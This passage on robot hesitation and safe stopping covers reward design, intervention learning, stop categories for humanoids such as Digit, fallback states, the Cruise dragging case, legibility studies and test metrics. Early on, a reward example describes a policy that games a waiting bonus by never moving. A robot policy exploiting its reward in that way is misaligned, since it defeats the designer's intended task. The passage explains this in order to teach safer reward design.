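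A common approach is to penalize the robot for being close to a person. Suppose the robot gets 10 points for fetching the cup, which takes two seconds, and loses *k* points for each second it spends near someone. It also loses half a point for each second it waits, and it gets zero points if it abandons the task. If the person at the table will leave in five seconds, going now earns 10 − 2*k* points and waiting earns 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. If the person is staying all afternoon, the robot can only go now or give up.

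| Penalty *k* | Person leaves in five seconds | Person stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes now (8 against 7.5) | Goes (8 against 0) |
| 3 | Waits (7.5 against 4) | Goes (4 against 0) |
| 6 | Waits (7.5 against −2) | Gives up (0 against −2) |

The robot never waits if the penalty is below 1.25, and if it is above 5, the robot never fetches anything from a table where someone is sitting. Penalties between these values work only if people leave soon enough. If people usually stay for 25 seconds, waiting loses 12.5 points, which is worse than giving up, so no value of *k* produces a robot that waits. The designer would instead have to reduce the number of points lost by waiting.

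The penalty's form matters as much as its size. A penalty for closeness alone applies even when the arm is still and the person walks up to it. This trains the arm to retreat, but it can also keep the arm away from every shared table. A penalty for speed near a person is zero when the arm pauses and small when it works slowly. However, it does not encourage an arm that has stopped in someone's path to move aside, so the reward also needs a penalty for blocking the person.

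Some designers might prefer to give the policy an explicit "wait" action. This makes pauses easy to count and avoids the drift that can occur when a policy has to learn to stand still, but rewarding the robot for using the action is risky. If each second of waiting earns 0.6 points and carries a penalty of 0.5, the robot gains 0.1 points per second by doing nothing. After 100 seconds it has as many points as it would get for fetching the cup, and with no time limit it will do best by never moving. A safer design gives no bonus for waiting, so the robot benefits from waiting only when this prevents a collision.

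Reinforcement learning also requires a robot to learn from many mistakes, so it should train in simulation rather than near real people. What it learns then depends on how the simulated people react. If they always step aside, the robot learns that it never has to wait, and if they walk on regardless, it learns to keep far away. A training set with both kinds of people, and some who hesitate, should produce more useful behaviour, though the earlier experiments on crowds suggest that the right mixture is hard to predict.

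### Learning from interventions

A supervisor can watch the policy control the robot and take over when the arm heads for someone's hand. The developers then add the correction to the training data. Corrections are most useful at these moments because they show how to recover from situations that the policy causes, while ordinary demonstrations mostly show situations that a skilled operator gets into.

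In these recordings, the outcome of a run depends on both the policy and the supervisor. Suppose the arm moves towards a hand for one second, the supervisor pulls it back for two, and the policy then finishes the job. If training treats the whole run as a success, it also reinforces the movement that made the supervisor intervene. Training should instead copy the two seconds of correction and mark the second before them as a mistake. People take time to react, so a policy that copies only the correction will learn to retreat as late as the supervisor did.

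Interventions also capture missed stops more reliably than needless ones. A supervisor will take the controls if the robot is about to miss a stop, but may sit through a stop it didn't need to make. A policy trained on such data will drift towards caution unless the supervisor can also tell the robot to carry on. Collecting corrections also takes longer as the policy improves. If one conflict in 100 still goes wrong, collecting 100 corrections takes about 10,000 conflicts.

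The safety controller could provide some of these corrections without a supervisor, since each time it stops the robot, the policy perhaps should have slowed down earlier. But the controller also stops for people who are standing still or walking past, so a policy trained to avoid every stop would also learn the separation formula's excess caution. Someone would still have to review the recordings and separate the stops that protected a person from those that didn't.

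## How the body stops, retreats or sits down

When a policy or safety controller triggers a stop, an arm bolted to a table can stop easily, but a robot on two legs needs power to stay upright.

### Three categories of stop

The electrical safety standard for machinery, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Fixed arm | Two-legged robot |
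|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | Brakes clamp the joints | Falls, unless something already supports it |
| 1 | Kept until the machine has stopped, then cut | Slows under control, then the brakes clamp | Falls when the power goes, unless its final posture is stable |
| 2 | Kept throughout | Motors hold the position | Keeps balancing |

A fixed arm can freeze without power because springs push its brakes shut and electricity holds them open. A category 0 stop therefore works even if all the software has crashed. A category 2 stop lets the arm resume immediately, but its motors stay powered, so a separate safety function has to check that the arm is standing still. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

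That restriction is awkward for humanoids. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that cutting a humanoid's power can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Agility's new Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds (129 kilograms), according to Koetsier's *Agility Launches Digit 5* (2026). If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases about 1,140 joules. Walking at 0.5 m/s, the robot has 16 joules of kinetic energy, about a seventieth as much.

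A walking robot can't halt in mid-stride either. In the simplest model of balance, an upside-down pendulum, the robot comes to rest only if it puts a foot down ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of *v*√(*h*/*g*), where *v* is its speed, *h* is the height of its centre of mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. With *h* at 0.9 metres, the foot has to land 15 centimetres ahead at 0.5 m/s and 30 centimetres ahead at 1 m/s. The robot therefore needs power, time for the swinging foot to land, and a clear patch of floor to stop. If a person's foot is there, the robot has to find another way to stop.

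A category 1 stop also has to end in a posture the robot can hold without motor power. Sitting and kneeling both work, but standing with locked joints works only until someone bumps into the robot. If its centre of mass is 10 centimetres inside the edge of its feet, a steady push at chest height of about 105 newtons, roughly the weight of an 11-kilogram suitcase, tips it over.

The harder problem is keeping the robot balanced during the stop. The small, independent override module that Carey recommends suits a fixed arm well because it only has to cut the power. On a humanoid, the module can command a controlled stop, but carrying it out depends on much more complicated balance software. If a controlled stop hasn't finished after a set time, safety controllers commonly cut the power, and a humanoid whose balance software has failed would then fall anyway.

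Designers therefore have to keep people out of the area where the robot could land. The *POSITRON Whitepaper* from Synapticon, a company that sells motor controllers, adds a fall zone to the protective separation distance. The arm in the earlier example needed 1.48 metres, so a humanoid with the same stopping performance that could topple 1.8 metres towards a person would need 3.28 metres. Adding the whole fall zone to every stop would make humanoids nearly useless in a busy aisle, so designers have a strong incentive to show that the robot can stop without falling, or to get it close to the floor first.

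### How Digit's stop developed

Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, has had most of these problems in turn. The company says that in the third generation, the only safety function was a remote emergency stop. It then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit would fall if it had trouble communicating with the controller.

This fall was probably a side effect of a sensible rule. A machine normally stops if no valid message arrives over its safety link within a set time, because a cut cable could otherwise block a stop command without being detected. A lost message only makes a fixed arm stop needlessly, but this robot needed power to stand, so the rule turned a radio fault into a new hazard.

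In response, Agility added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which also triggers when communication fails. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until Digit has stopped gently without falling over. Customers' staff also got a pendant they could use to intervene. Agility judged that these measures still couldn't guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept every deployed Digit behind barriers.

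Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, said in a talk covered by Tech Briefs (2025) that the safety methods used for mobile warehouse robots don't carry over to humanoids. Those robots keep away from things and stop when a person gets too close, whereas a humanoid is useful because it touches things. Wise also distinguished *collaborative* safety, in which a person and a robot can handle the same object at the same time, from *cooperative* safety, in which they can share a space but don't touch the same things. She said in 2025 that no humanoid had achieved even cooperative safety.

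Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) describes a robot that monitors for people and responds by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (quoted in Pearl, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*, 2026). Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Ars Technica that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) adds that Digit 5 can move out of an approaching person's way or stand still while someone passes.

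Sitting brings a heavy body close to the floor and into a posture where the motors can lose power safely, but it takes time. A robot that lowers itself by half a metre, speeding up at 2 m/s² over the first half of the descent and slowing down at the same rate over the rest, takes one second. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres in that time, not counting the time the robot needs to detect them. Sitting is therefore suitable when the person is still a few steps away. If someone is already within reach, standing still is probably better, because the robot's knees and hips sweep through space as it sits.

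Agility's promotional video shows Digit 5 dropping to its knees as a person comes round a corner, which is a demanding case because the corner hides people until they are close. But one filmed descent can't show how often the robot would miss a person or lose its balance on the way down. The 65,000 hours that Agility reports for its robots can't show this either, because the Digits in the field worked behind barriers. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit similarly argues that polished demonstrations leave out the rare and ambiguous situations that decide whether a robot is safe. His argument is fair, though iMerit has a commercial interest in it.

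The rest of Digit 5's behaviour near people has so far only been announced. Agility plans early access for mid-2027 and wider availability late that year, and in November MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) still described the robot as in development. Its responses depend on AI that detects people and runs on an NVIDIA computer. Certifying such a detector is a separate problem.

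Agility is also adding protection from outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics that includes a pendant for stopping a robot and systems that give Digit information beyond what its own sensors detect. External sensors could help with the blind corner, but they make the robot depend on communication again, so it must make a controlled stop whenever the link is lost. The pendant is useful as a last resort, but a robot walking at 1 m/s travels another metre if the supervisor takes one second to react.

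### Standards for robots that have to balance

Designers have no finished standard for judging which of these stops is good enough. A report by the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still. The planned international standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for industrial sites. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", which ISO defines as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged and four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels.

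In 2026, the standard was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consultation on it. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots*, a preprint from August 2026, confirms that no standard specific to these machines had been published by then. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the drafting, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication around mid-2028, a year after the first customers are due to receive Digit 5.

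The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out homes, remotely driven robots, and hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. It also deals only with the robot itself, and ISO plans a second part on installing robots for particular jobs. The choice of fallback depends largely on the job, so even the finished first part will probably leave much of that choice to the installer.

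The related American document, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, is a technical report, which normally gives guidance instead of binding requirements. Agility, which is helping to write it, lists it as still in preparation. It would supplement the R15.08 series on industrial mobile robots. According to ANSI, the published parts of that series cover the manufacturer, the installation and the user.

China is at an earlier stage with mandatory rules. On 2 December 2026, Xinhua reported that the industry ministry would invite comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start developing nine mandatory standards, including one on humanoid ethics and one on mechanical safety.

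### Choosing a fallback state

Stopping a robot partway through a task can create a hazard. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) therefore advises engineers to define approved exit states in advance and check that the robot reaches them. The right state depends on what the robot is doing at the time.

| Situation | Hold still with power on | Sit down | Back away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a heavy load | Good for a short time | Could trap someone's feet under the load | Good if the robot can see behind itself |
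| Carrying a hot pan | Good if it slows gently | Could spill, and brings the pan within a child's reach | Good if slow and level |
| Person leaning on the robot | Usually best | Removes the person's support | Removes the person's support |
| Standing in an exit | Blocks the way | Blocks the way and is harder to move | Best if there is free space |

A robot with a heavy load shouldn't simply open its grippers. Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (22.7 kilograms). Holding that load 40 centimetres in front of the robot's own centre of mass moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 6 centimetres, and the robot leans back to compensate. Letting go would drop the load on whatever is below and immediately shift the centre of mass back by about 6 centimetres. The better fallback is to hold on, then lower the load under control once the space beneath is clear.

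A robot carrying a pan of hot liquid can spill it by braking too hard, causing the injury that the stop should prevent. In a pan 28 centimetres wide, braking at 2.5 m/s² tilts the liquid so that it rises about 3.6 centimetres at the front edge. Braking at 0.5 m/s² raises it only about 0.7 centimetres. Sloshing can push it higher in both cases. But from a speed of 0.5 m/s, the gentler stop takes 25 centimetres instead of 5. The robot should carry hot liquids slowly and keep a larger gap from people, so that it never needs to brake hard.

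Yielding is dangerous if a person is leaning on the robot, for example after stumbling. Song and colleagues found that policies learned to avoid people better from demonstrations of retreating than from demonstrations of pausing, but retreating here would remove the person's support. Cutting power would be worse, since the person's weight could topple a robot with locked joints. The robot should keep balancing, push back only as much as it needs to stay upright, and call for help if the person doesn't straighten up.

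A robot blocking an exit should move, even though moving near people carries some risk. During a fire alarm, a 129-kilogram robot sitting in a doorway is a serious obstacle. Engineers can make this less likely by forbidding the robot to wait in doorways and marking parking places along its route. If an alarm sounds while it is in a doorway, it should move slowly to the nearest free space, and the people there should be able to see where it is going.

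A light curtain can't detect that the gripper is holding a pan, so a simple safety controller can't choose among these states by itself. The main program could keep an approved exit ready at all times, and the safety controller could trigger the latest one. SARA shield already does something similar with braking by checking a stopping manoeuvre before each movement. The exit has to stay valid while the robot carries it out. For example, the robot can't safely put the pan on the table if someone has just put a hand there.

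Gill-Lakhowal suggests testing exits by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points in the task and comparing what it does with the approved plan. Random interruptions can miss a short dangerous moment. If a 20-second task is dangerous for only 0.2 seconds, 100 random interruptions have a 37% chance of all missing that moment. About 300 interruptions reduce the chance to 5%. Engineers should therefore also time some interruptions for when the robot grasps, lifts and lets go.

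### When the fallback caused the injury

The clearest example of a harmful fallback involved a driverless taxi. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, owned by General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath. It travelled about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 miles an hour, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The pedestrian survived with serious injuries.

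In its November 2023 recall report to the federal road safety regulator, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision and therefore commanded the car to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. The recall covered 950 vehicles, and the new software was meant to keep a car stationary after a crash like this one. Exponent, an engineering firm hired for Cruise's investigation, reported in January 2024 that the woman's feet and lower legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.

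Pulling over is a sensible response to a scraped door, because a stopped car can cause further crashes. The mistake was to let one classification select the fallback without checking that the space under and around the car was clear. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, pulling over is worthwhile only when the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 10,000. When the tracker has lost track of a pedestrian immediately after the car hit her, the data can't justify that level of confidence.

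A humanoid could make the same error indoors if it knocked someone over, lost track of them below its camera's view, and then sat down. An arm could do so by backing away with a person's sleeve caught in its gripper. After any unexpected contact, the robot should therefore not retreat or lower itself as usual until it has found the person or someone has checked.

A robot arm that freezes against someone's chest can keep them pinned, so industrial robots need a way for people to move the joints without motor power. If the arm can sense the contact force, reversing a few centimetres along the path it just took is often a good option, because that space was free a moment ago. It should stop reversing if the force rises.

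### Restarting

A robot in a safe posture can still hurt people when it leaves that posture. The Cruise taxi had stopped, then dragged the pedestrian when it moved again. A robot therefore needs at least as much evidence to start moving again as it does to stop.

Whether a person has to confirm or command a restart depends on the kind of stop. Under speed and separation monitoring, a robot may resume by itself once the person has moved far enough away. After an emergency stop, releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only allows someone to give a separate start command. The Siemens humanoid cell also needs an operator's confirmation, because its light curtain no longer detects a person who has walked all the way through it.

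A humanoid that works without barriers has no enclosed space that an operator can inspect from outside. The person with the pendant may be 30 metres away, behind a rack. A reasonable rule would let anyone stop the robot but accept a restart only from someone who can see it, or from sensors that cover the floor around it, including the area its body hides.

Automatic restarts also need a margin. If the example arm stops when a person is 1.48 metres away and resumes at 1.49, someone shifting their weight at the boundary will make it start and stop repeatedly. Resuming at 1.80 metres, and only after the person has stayed beyond that distance for a second, prevents most of this. The extra second is unnecessary when the person has really left, but avoiding repeated false starts near someone's hands is worth the short delay.

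Before it moves again, the robot also has to check that its joints are in their recorded positions, that its grip has held, and that nobody is leaning on it. It should discard any action chunk left over from before the stop, because the person may have taken the cup in the meantime. If a fault stopped the robot, somebody has to find the cause before it moves. When the same fault has stopped a whole fleet, restarting one robot first is safer than restarting 150 at once.

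A seated humanoid needs particular care when getting up because it must shift its weight over its feet and move its knees and torso through space that people may have entered while it was down. Digit 5 uses lights and sounds to warn people when it is about to move, according to Claims Journal. A warning helps only if people have time to step back, so the robot should wait after giving it, check the space again, and rise slowly enough to sit back down if someone comes near. If it can't confirm that the space is clear, it should stay seated and ask for help.

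## How people read a robot's pause

Someone near a paused robot can usually tell only from its movement whether it is waiting for them or about to carry on. People face the same problem with each other. When two people reach for the same cup, their hands often slow down, jerk or draw back before one person takes it. The roboticist AJung Moon has studied whether robots can use these movements too.

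### Hesitation copied from human arms

Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011), in *Did you see it hesitate?*, recorded people reaching out and pulling back, with and without hesitation, and reproduced the motions on a robot arm with six joints. They showed videos of the people and the robot to 86 survey respondents, who scored whether they saw a hesitation. The respondents recognised it in the robot as well as in the people.

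In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) turned the recordings into a design rule, the Acceleration-based Hesitation Profile. An acceleration profile describes when and how hard a hand speeds up or brakes, whatever it is reaching for, so engineers can apply it to new movements. For example, an arm that speeds up at 2 m/s² for 0.3 seconds reaches 0.6 m/s. An abrupt stop might brake the arm at 6 m/s² and halt it in 0.1 seconds, after 3 centimetres. A hesitation might brake it at 2 m/s², stop it after 9 centimetres, and keep accelerating it backwards so that the hand draws away.

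People recognised the profile as hesitation both when watching the robot and when working beside it. But compared with the abrupt stops typical of industrial robots, it made no significant difference to how they judged the robot or how well the team performed. This shows that people can recognise a signal without getting much benefit from it, though it doesn't prove that the two stops are equally good.

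### When the robot doesn't always give way

Moon's next design, the Negotiative Hesitation Generator, did improve teamwork. *Negotiating with robots* (2017) describes how it produces hesitant movements in real time as the person responds, so that the person and the robot can settle who goes first. In experiments designed to make the two compete for the same objects, conflicts ended sooner and task results were significantly better, without putting the person at risk. In a 2021 article, Moon reports positive results for the generator compared with a robot that stopped without negotiating.

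The improvement may not come from the gesture alone. The 2012 profile avoided collisions the same way an ordinary stop does, whereas the negotiating robot sometimes went first. In *The Cobot Experience* (2020), an interview published by the robot equipment company Robotiq, Moon calls a robot that always yields "highly frustrating" and says pairs finished much faster when the robot negotiated. To separate the effect of gesturing from that of going first, a study could compare the generator with a robot that goes first equally often but doesn't gesture.

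Moon also found that people tend to yield to a very persistent robot. A designer can adjust how readily the robot gives way, but as of 2020 Moon had not studied how different settings affect people. A factory would have an incentive to choose a persistent setting, and workers might then keep pulling their hands back for the robot. Negotiation is therefore best kept for conflicts over whose turn it is, with a separate safety function that stops the arm if the person doesn't yield.

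### Backing off at a doorway

A wheeled robot without arms can signal by moving its whole body. For *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021), Hetherington, Lee and colleagues filmed a robot meeting a pedestrian at a doorway. The robot was 83 centimetres long, approached at 0.7 m/s and yielded in five different ways. Online, 102 people watched the silent videos in random order. After each video, they said who should enter first and rated the robot on seven-point scales.

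| Way of yielding | What the robot did | Comprehension compared with retreating | Trust compared with retreating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Stopped abruptly, then backed up 10 cm | – | – |
| Nudge | Stopped, then turned towards the doorway twice | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Tilt | Stopped, then turned away from the doorway | 0.5 lower | No significant difference |
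| Decelerate | Slowed over the last metre | 0.7 lower | 0.35 lower |
| Stop | Stopped abruptly | 0.8 lower | 0.35 lower |

Viewers understood the retreat correctly 85% of the time, compared with 75% for the plain stop and the nudge. Hetherington and colleagues had expected the nudge to do best because it resembles a person waving someone through. I worry less about the people who misread the nudge than about how sure viewers were. It had the second-highest confidence score, so some viewers may have been confident in a wrong reading.

 

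Every video showed the robot yielding, so "me first" was always the right answer. The study therefore could not measure how often people would wrongly walk in front of a robot that was about to carry on. Slowing down gradually was not significantly better than stopping abruptly on any measure, although Hetherington and colleagues cite research on driverless cars in which early, smooth braking helped pedestrians decide sooner whether a car was yielding. The robot had one metre in which to slow visibly, much less than a car has.

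### How far and how fast to back off

Reinhardt and Bengler, in *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (2021), studied how a robot's size affects the retreat people expect. Fifty people in virtual reality each saw five delivery robots, drawn from 50 sizes between 17.5 centimetres and 1.2 metres long. For each robot, seen from the front and from the side, they set the shortest retreat that would still show it was giving way, and the speed they preferred.

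For a robot seen from the side, the average answer fits a straight line:

retreat = 0.506 + 0.200 × robot length (in metres)

A robot half a metre long should back off 0.606 metres, and one a metre long should back off 0.706 metres, only about 17% further. Individual answers varied widely, with a mean of 0.64 metres and a standard deviation of 0.34 metres.

These distances are much longer than the 10 centimetres that worked at the doorway. For a robot of that length seen from the front, Reinhardt and Bengler's model gives 68 centimetres. Their participants already knew what the retreat meant and had watched a 1.2-metre example, which may have led them to expect a longer one. They were also choosing an ideal retreat, which is a different task from understanding one.

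Duration may be a better guide than distance for designing a robot's retreat. The retreats people designed lasted about one second on average. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a one-second retreat of 19 centimetres helped people respond more efficiently than a three-second retreat of 54 centimetres. Retreats that cover less distance are also easier to make safe. To move back 61 centimetres in a second with smooth acceleration and braking, a robot has to reach about 1.2 m/s, possibly towards someone behind it. With a top speed of 0.5 m/s, which new Chinese standards suggest for humanoids near people, it would cover 25 centimetres in the same time, which is probably enough.

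### Showing how unsure the robot is

A robot that backs away from a doorway shows the person that they should go first. A robot may also need to show that it hasn't decided what to do. *Dance2Hesitate*, published in March 2026, provides recordings that robots might learn this from. The researchers asked dancers to reach for a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant and extreme hesitancy. Eleven dancers guided a robot arm by hand, producing 66 recordings, and 14 reached with their own arms, producing 84. The dancers also recorded 70 whole-body movements, all showing extreme hesitancy.

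Every recording had the same start and target, so differences between the hesitancy levels should mostly reflect the hesitancy itself. The researchers suggest using these data to train a robot with a "hesitancy slider", but they have not yet tested whether observers can tell the levels apart. Nobody else was reaching for the tower, so the recordings may teach a robot to look unsure about a delicate task rather than to give way to a person.

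*Anatomy of Uncertainty*, from July 2026, tests what observers see. It splits the velocity **v** of a robot's gripper into movement towards the target and movement around it. The first part is *ρ* = **v** · **ĝ**, where **ĝ** is a unit vector pointing at the target. The gripper is approaching when *ρ* is positive, pausing or circling when it is zero, and retreating when it is negative. In this scheme, a curious robot looks at the target from several angles as it approaches, while a hesitant one keeps switching between approaching and retreating.

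The researchers animated four versions of the same reach and asked 55 people to choose a description for each from six options, including "none" and "other".

| Intended state | Pauses | Total time paused | Retreats | People who chose the intended state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 1 | 1.7 s | 0 | 47 of 55 |
| Curious | 2 | 2.5 s | 0 | 29 of 55 |
| Hesitant | 5 | 8.4 s | 3 slow | 34 of 55 |
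| Fearful | 4 | 5.0 s | 1 abrupt, with shivering | 38 of 55 |

Fourteen people mistook the hesitant robot for a fearful one. In their own words, they most often described it as "confused". The scores probably overstate how well the design works, because participants saw all four animations together and could assign some labels by elimination.

In a second part of the study, participants compared pairs of animations that differed in one feature. The robot looked more hesitant to 54 of the 55 participants when it retreated five times instead of once. Longer retreats, longer pauses and a gentler approach also had clear effects, but the abruptness of the retreat did not. Most of the same changes also made the fearful robot look more fearful, which helps explain why people confused hesitation and fear.

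Repeated retreats are a poor way for a robot to yield. A person waiting to take a cup needs to know whether the robot will stay back, and an arm that advances and withdraws five times suggests that it might not. If the robot is going to give way, it seems better for it to retreat once and then stay still.

### A fault, an invitation or a refusal

*Dance2Hesitate* notes that people may read the same pause as caution in one setting and as a malfunction or an obstruction in another. If they think the robot has broken down, they may reach past it or try to move it, and then be in the way when it starts again.

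*Walking with Robots* uses the term "halting problem" for bystanders' uncertainty about whether a stopped robot is yielding or stuck. In one of its cases, a cleaning robot at an airport gate got caught in the flow of passengers leaving a plane. Pedestrians also take cues from one another, so when one person steps around a robot, others adjust their paths too. If the robot then moves off, as one did with the pedestrians who took its stop for an invitation, it can disrupt several people at once.

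Hesitation in speech can sound like a refusal. In *To 'errr' is robot*, Chen and Yao (2026) showed 63 people videos in which a humanoid robot answered requests and questions, sometimes fluently and sometimes with hesitations. In a later memory test, participants were significantly more likely to remember the hesitant answers as rejections. Another 59 people heard the same conversations as exchanges between humans, and the bias was about the same size.

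The experiments tested memory of other people's conversations, so they don't show how someone would respond to a robot in person. They do suggest a drawback to fillers such as the "So…" that Bohus and Horvitz's robot used to gain time. A robot that says "um" before handing over the cup may lead the person to withdraw the request. "Yes, one moment" would gain the same time and make it clearer that the robot will hand over the cup.

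### When two polite agents wait for each other

A clear pause can still cause a deadlock if the person also pauses. Two agents can also get stuck while moving, if both step to the same side and then both step back. In Robohub's *the pedestrian experiment*, two simulated robots trying to pass each other did this until each had turned five times. They were so alike that both made the same correction each time.

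One way out is for the robot to commit to a side early. *Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) represents the robot's preference as a number *z*, which is positive for left, negative for right and zero when the robot is undecided. A simple rule of this kind is:

d*z*/d*t* = −*z* + *u* tanh(*z*) + *b*

Here *u* is the attention the robot pays to the approaching person, and *b* is a built-in preference for one side. If *u* is below 1 and *b* is zero, any small preference fades and the robot keeps heading straight for the person. If *u* is above 1, a small preference grows. With *u* = 2 and time in seconds, a preference of 0.01 takes about four seconds to reach 0.5. With *b* = 0.5, it grows from zero to 0.5 in about 0.7 seconds. If the robot and person are closing at 2 m/s, they get about 8 metres closer in the first case and 1.4 metres closer in the second.

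The method works even if the person walks straight ahead and never reacts, and the researchers also tested it with people. A robot's built-in preference for one side should match local habits, because a robot that moves left among people who usually keep right will create the conflict the preference is meant to prevent.

At the table there is no side to choose, so the robot can break the tie by retreating. In a handover, it can choose based on which hands the person holds out. *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019) describes an arm that can offer an object to either of a person's hands. One outstretched hand shows a preference, but two mean that either will do, so the robot should choose quickly instead of waiting for a clearer signal. The arm can also change its choice after it starts moving, and it should abandon the handover if the person walks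 away.

### Fast stops and readable stops

An abrupt stop often protects a person best but is the hardest to read, because it looks much the same whether the robot is yielding, has lost its connection or has detected a fault. A gradual stop gives more warning but needs more room. The example arm moving at 1 m/s needs a separation distance of 1.48 metres if it brakes at 2.5 m/s². If it braked at 1 m/s², it would take one second to stop and need 2.74 metres. It would then slow down for many more people who were only passing.

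The doorway study suggests a better compromise. Its most readable cue began with the same abrupt stop as its least readable one, but the robot then backed up 10 centimetres. A robot can therefore brake as hard as safety requires and then back up to make the stop easier to read, without increasing its stopping distance. It still needs to make the usual checks before backing up.

A robot arm can draw back to show why it has paused, but only while its motors have power. They have none after a category 0 or category 1 stop, so the arm can't use movement to explain the most serious stops. Lights and sounds, like those Digit 5 uses before it moves, could instead show whether the robot is waiting for the person, waiting for an operator or out of order, if they run on a separate power supply.

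## Testing and certifying that a robot hesitates when it should

To test whether an arm hesitates at the right moments, a developer has to record what happened each time a person got in the way, not just whether the arm finished its tasks. Five measures cover most of what the developer needs to know.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stops | Conflicts in which the gap fell below the protective separation distance, divided by all conflicts | Dividing by all trials, including those where nobody came near |
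| Needless stops | Stops and slowdowns that the person's actual path didn't require, per hour of work | Leaving out slowdowns |
| Reaction time | Time from the person's first movement until the robot slows, and until it stands still | Reporting only the average |
| Closest approach | Smallest gap, compared with the gap required at the robot's speed at that moment | Using one fixed distance for every speed |
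| Correct restarts | Pauses after which the robot resumed promptly and only once its path was clear, divided by all pauses | Treating a robot that never resumes as safe |

A collision rate describes how well an arm hesitates only if it is calculated over the trials in which a person reaches into the arm's path. If a person does so in 20 of 1,000 trials and the arm hits the hand in 5 of those 20, the rate is 25%, compared with 0.5% over all trials. A mean stopping time can hide the slow stop that is most likely to injure someone. If 99 stops take 0.3 seconds and one takes 2 seconds, the mean is only 0.32 seconds. A fixed limit on how close the arm may come to a person, such as HARP-Bench's 10 centimetres, is too strict for an arm that is standing still and far too lax for one moving at 1 m/s.

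Needless stops are the hardest to count because nobody sees what would have happened if the robot had carried on. In simulation, a developer can replay the same episode with the stop disabled. With real people, the developer can compare the person's recorded path with the robot's planned movement, and count a stop as needless if the person and robot would have stayed far enough apart. This is an estimate, since the person may have changed course because the robot stopped.

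### What a success rate leaves out

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested learned policies on a real arm, with and without a safety filter called PACS. The arm sorted blocks beside a person, took blocks from a moving hand, and put a fork into a mouth. The scored feeding runs used a printed face. With 30 runs per setting, the policies completed 79% of runs without the filter and 80% with it. But every run without the filter broke a safety limit at some point, so the rate of runs that were both successful and safe was 0% without it and 80% with it. A developer who measured only task success would miss this difference.

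A moment counted as unsafe if the person could have reached the arm while it was carrying too much energy, whether or not they touched, so the 0% doesn't mean that the arm hit someone in every run. This definition is sensible for a test near people, because a robot should not get credit for avoiding a collision only by luck.

The same gap appears in tests without people. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) rescored existing simulated tests for eight kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as pressing on something with more than 200 newtons or tilting a held object by more than 15 degrees. Fifteen policies completed over 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one safety rule. GR00T N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA but was safe less often (72.0% against 77.4%).

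Fan and colleagues also scored the severity of each violation, because a pass-or-fail rule treats contacts of 201 and 500 newtons alike. They divided the excess over the limit by 200 newtons and capped the result at 1, so the two contacts score 0.005 and 1. A test with people could score closest approach similarly, since a gap 5 centimetres too small is much less serious than one 60 centimetres too small.

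### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot arm meets a reaching hand in 20 trials and never hits it. If its true collision rate is *p*, the chance of 20 clean trials is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 0.139. The 95% upper bound on the collision rate is therefore about 14%. Even a perfect score in one of HABIT's 20-trial evaluations would be compatible with a collision rate of about one in seven.

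| Conflicts without a collision | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a robot has no collisions in more than about 50 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its collision rate is close to three divided by the number of trials. With 20 trials, a single collision raises the bound from 14% to about 22%.

The calculation assumes the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose 300 trials involve only ten people, and the robot either always notices a given person or never does. The trials then provide only as much evidence about new people as ten trials would, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. A tester should therefore vary people, clothing, lighting and approach directions before adding repetitions.

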